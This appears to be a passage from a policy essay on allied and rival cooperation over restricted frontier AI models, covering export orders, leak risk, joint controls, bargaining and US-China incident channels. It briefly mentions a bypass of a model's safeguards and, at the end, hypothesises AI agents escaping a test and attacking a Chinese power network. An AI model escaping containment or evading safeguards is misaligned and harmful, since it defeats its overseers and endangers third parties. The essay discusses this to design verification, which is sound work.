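Under these rules, the 12 June order would have lapsed on 19 June unless Commerce had justified it to institutes such as AISI. Officials would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws. They would also have had to explain why vetted partners lost access to Mythos because of a way around Fable's safeguards, even though Mythos already had fewer safeguards.

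Appeals could go to a panel of two technical experts from each government, which would review the evidence within ten days and publish an unclassified summary. A lawsuit is too slow for a dispute that may last 18 days. The US government is unlikely to let foreigners overrule a security decision, so the panel could only make a recommendation, which the president could reject in writing. Partners would keep access to the developer's previous model in the meantime.

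A president could still ignore all of this, but that would be harder if Congress wrote the notice period into export control law. Even without a law, each broken promise would be on record, and other allies could judge how far to trust the guarantee.

### Wider access and the risk of leaks

Every additional partner is another organisation that an attacker could break into or bribe. Suppose each partner has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With 20 partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 per cent. With 200 partners, it is about 87 per cent. To bring that back down to 18 per cent, each partner would have to cut its own risk to 0.1 per cent.

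It is reasonable to let many organisations use a model remotely but to let very few hold a copy of its weights. A developer that notices an intruder using a partner's account can limit the harm by closing that account, as Anthropic closed the GTG-1002 accounts, but nobody can take back stolen weights.

The United States would have to weigh the benefit of admitting each candidate against the expected harm. If a candidate's access is worth 1 unit and a leak would do 50 units of damage, the United States should admit it only if its chance of leaking is below 2 per cent. This rule would exclude many small clinics and town councils, which have the weakest security and need the most help. A national cyber agency could help protect thousands of such organisations through one well-guarded account, using the model to search their software for flaws and sending them the fixes.

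The restrictions on a closed model should also expire once an open-weight model can do the same things, because keeping the closed model from a Portuguese hospital, for example, would then protect nobody.

### Joint controls and shared tests

Joint export controls need the consent of every country whose firms could supply the restricted goods instead. For chip-making machines, that means at least the Netherlands and Japan. Calcara and Meyers think a grand strategic agreement on AI between the EU and the United States is not feasible for now, but that a "club" of democracies could later develop a joint policy on industry and economic security. They also recommend planning together for retaliation. This addresses a weakness, because China can punish one member and spare the rest. Members would find it easier to join a control if they had agreed beforehand to share the losses from retaliation,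 for instance by supplying one another with scarce minerals.

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's test instead of repeating it. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories, though each still decides which medicines to approve. For frontier models, the obstacle is partly legal, because the EU requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models and the United States has no equivalent federal requirement. An agreement would therefore work in only one direction at first. The AI Office could start by accepting AISI's or CAISI's results as evidence and drawing its own conclusions.

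Recognising another country's tests saves work but removes a second chance to catch a mistake. If one institute's test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models, and a second institute's test misses the same share independently, only 1 per cent will get past both. Many countries had relied on the American regulator's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. Governments could share routine tests and repeat the few that matter most, such as those for help with biological weapons.

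### Safety standards as a condition of market access

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose an "economic entente" in which democracies would open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. They think export controls can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power those capabilities require. They expect rival states to skimp on safety checks to stay ahead, and want to make profit depend on those checks.

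The proposal depends on the coalition being large enough that developers would lose more revenue by leaving its market than they would spend to meet its standard. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in revenue would have to spend $1 billion to comply. It would leave a country that accounts for 1 per cent of its revenue, since it would lose only $400 million. If a coalition that accounts for 30 per cent imposed the same standard, the developer would comply because leaving would cost it $12 billion.

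Catalini and colleagues suggest making compliance easy to check with cryptographic receipts, which are digital proofs of which version of a model produced an answer. A regulator in Seoul could use a receipt to confirm that a company is running the model that passed the test, but not that the test itself was good.

The coalition would be strongest if the United States joined, but the US administration opposes binding rules of this kind. If it did not join, a standard that kept American models out of Europe and Japan could provoke tariffs, as the EU's digital laws already have. The standard would also restrict ordinary businesses much more than criminals, who could download an open-weight model.

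### Bargaining by middle powers

Allies could also pool their influence over the United States. Reiners finds it understandable that the EU and Canada want to band together to strengthen their bargaining position. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments use strengths such as Dutch lithography and Taiwanese chip manufacturing to obtain enforceable guarantees of continued access.

Using these chokepoints as a threat would be dangerous. If the Netherlands withheld machines or spare parts from factories that make American companies' chips, ASML would lose sales and Europe would soon run short of chips too. Joint purchasing is a more credible form of leverage. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and ten governments negotiating one contract could insist on terms that none could get alone, though the contract couldn't make a company disobey an order from the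 US government.

The United States could respond by making separate offers. If five countries would each gain 2 units by holding out together for a guarantee, and the United States offers one of them 3 units to sign alone, that country does better by accepting. The other four then lose much of their bargaining power. The five countries could discourage this tactic by asking for a clause that extends any concession to all of them, so that the United States would have to give 15 units in total if it offered 3 to one country. They would have to insist on the clause before any of them received a tempting offer.

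### Easier subjects and the EU-US dialogue

Calcara and Meyers would begin cooperation with older kinds of chip. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* suggests public datasets for research on health, weather and energy. The EU and the United States agreed in 2023 to work together on AI in such fields. Hospitals wouldn't need to exchange patients' records, because each could train a shared model on its own data and send only the changes to the model. Outsiders can sometimes still identify patients from those changes.

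These projects could be useful in themselves, but they are unlikely to lead to cooperation on security. The Trade and Technology Council also began with technical work and faded without settling who could use a restricted model. Subjects are often easy to cooperate on because little depends on them. Calcara and Meyers' suggestion of regular talks to avoid surprises is more promising. The talks would take only officials' time, and they are meant to prevent surprises like the June order.

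The EU and the United States have been discussing a dialogue of this sort since at least April 2026. In June, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen was to lead talks with Washington about the EU's digital proceedings against American companies, according to a Handelsblatt report relayed in *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026). Later that month, a Commission delegation in Washington discussed a wider agenda that included AI and cyber security. In *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), a September AFP report published by Digital Journal, Virkkunen played down the differences between EU and US regulation.

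The dialogue appears to have produced no published agreement, and the German Marshall Fund describes it as only planned. If talks begin with the EU's cases against American companies, they will start with the subject on which the two sides disagree most. Officials could discuss AI incidents and access to models separately, so that a fine for Google wouldn't delay a warning about a cyberattack.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

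Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He feared that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI could dominate other countries militarily and repress its own people more effectively. He therefore favoured an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority, and they would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. More countries would join until even the adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Anthropic would be one of the entente's main suppliers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this strategy.

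Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that developers are closer to building AI that surpasses people than to knowing how to control it. If so, whoever won the race would be the first to lose control of such an AI, and an entente that hurried to stay ahead would make that loss of control more likely. Tegmark wanted each country to impose safety standards on its own AI companies, as it does on drug makers. The United States and China would both have a selfish reason to do this, and could then press other countries to follow.

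Much of the disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is about what rivals would do if democracies slowed down. Suppose slowing down lowers the chance of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points, and losing control would do 100 units of damage. Slowing down then prevents 5 units of expected damage. But if rivals keep going, their chance of taking the lead rises by 20 points. If their lead would do 40 units of damage, that adds 8 units of expected damage, and the democracies do better to keep racing. If rivals slow down too, those 8 units disappear and slowing down is the better choice. Tegmark's proposal therefore needs some assurance that China will act on its own interest in safety, and Amodei's needs a lead large enough to leave time for safety work.

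The American lead in computing power is much larger than its narrow lead in models, which supports Amodei's emphasis on chips. But an entente that believed Chinese developers were close behind would have little time for caution.

Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. This need not contradict his earlier view, because a country that is ahead has something to offer in negotiations. But the entente was supposed to persuade rivals to give up competing, while an agreement on pace has to work when they can still compete.

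### Democracy as an entry requirement

Pax Silica includes non-democracies, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 leaders in Evian that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, and Kazakhstan joined the coalition in June 2026. These countries have money, energy or minerals that the AI supply chain needs, and the coalition would be weaker without them.

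A government's political system matters more for access to restricted models. An elected government with independent courts is less likely to use a hacking model against journalists, and its citizens are more likely to find out if it does. But a careless ministry in a democracy could leak more than a well-run one in the Gulf, so a trusted-partner scheme would need to examine both how a partner guards the model and what it may do with it.

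Some Europeans also want to limit who takes part. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the EU should cooperate on AI chips only with highly trusted partners, according to UA.News' *Virkkunen urges cooperation on AI chips only with highly trusted partners*. When asked who they were, she named the United States, saying it has traditionally been the EU's closest partner on security and technology.

InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that European Council President António Costa named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places where the EU could promote discussion of wider standards. The G7 would suit an agreement on restricted models, since its members are all democracies and mostly close allies. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so it is a better place to agree on warnings about runaway systems.

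### China's organisation and the American letter

China is building its own coalition. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai and presented it as a way for developing countries to share in AI and its governance.

In a draft letter of August 2026, the State Department asks partners to stay out of such rival initiatives. According to Stanciuc, the letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, and it contains the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It does not name China. Kazakhstan had alarmed Washington by joining both Pax Silica and China's AI framework, presumably the Shanghai organisation. Reuters, which first reported the draft, could not establish when Washington would send it or whether it would change first.

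The United States has good reason to worry about countries that belong to both organisations, because a member that learns which companies American investigators suspect of smuggling could warn those companies or pass their names to the Chinese government. But most of what either organisation discusses is far less sensitive. Countries that need Chinese models because they are cheap, and American chips because they are better, may resent having to choose, and some may choose China. The United States could get most of the protection it wants by sharing sensitive information only with members that promise to guard it.

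The United States also talks to China. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI dialogue. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that Trump has signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November. Talking to a rival about accidents is different from joining its organisation, but partners who receive the letter could fairly ask why they may not do both.

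### What rivals could safely share

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some of the most dangerous technology of the Cold War. In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviets the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site to try out ways of checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

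Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for similar opportunities in AI. They judged areas of research by four risks:

- The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

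Safety research often carries some of these risks. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may reveal what a government knows about them.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation: verification, meaning ways to check claims about someone else's AI, such as whether a data centre has carried out a training run above an agreed size, and shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for safety work. Both can help even if neither side learns how the other's models work. The paper compares risks but does not measure benefits, so the areas it identifies as safest to share may not be the most valuable.

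American and Chinese researchers already work together a great deal. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The American and Chinese governments have cooperated much less, although in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some forms of cooperation require trust because a partner could use what it receives to do harm. Others require only a shared interest, because each side would want to take part even if it expected the other to act in bad faith.

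| Activity | What a hostile participant could do | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Using a restricted model | Attack with it | Vetted defenders in close allies |
| Sharing an unfixed flaw | Exploit it before the fix | The software's maker and a few agencies |
| Matching chip controls | Take over the blocked sales | Every country with a rival supplier |
| Research on verification | Learn how to evade the checks | Rivals as well as allies |
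| Warning of a runaway system | Lie about the cause | Any country the system might reach |

Suppose an American developer's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick call from Washington to explain what had happened would help both governments, even if they disliked each other. But a government could also use such a call to disguise a real attack as an accident, so Beijing would want evidence. If the developer had kept records of what its agents did, and the two governments had agreed in advance how to check such records, Beijing would not have to rely on Washington's word.
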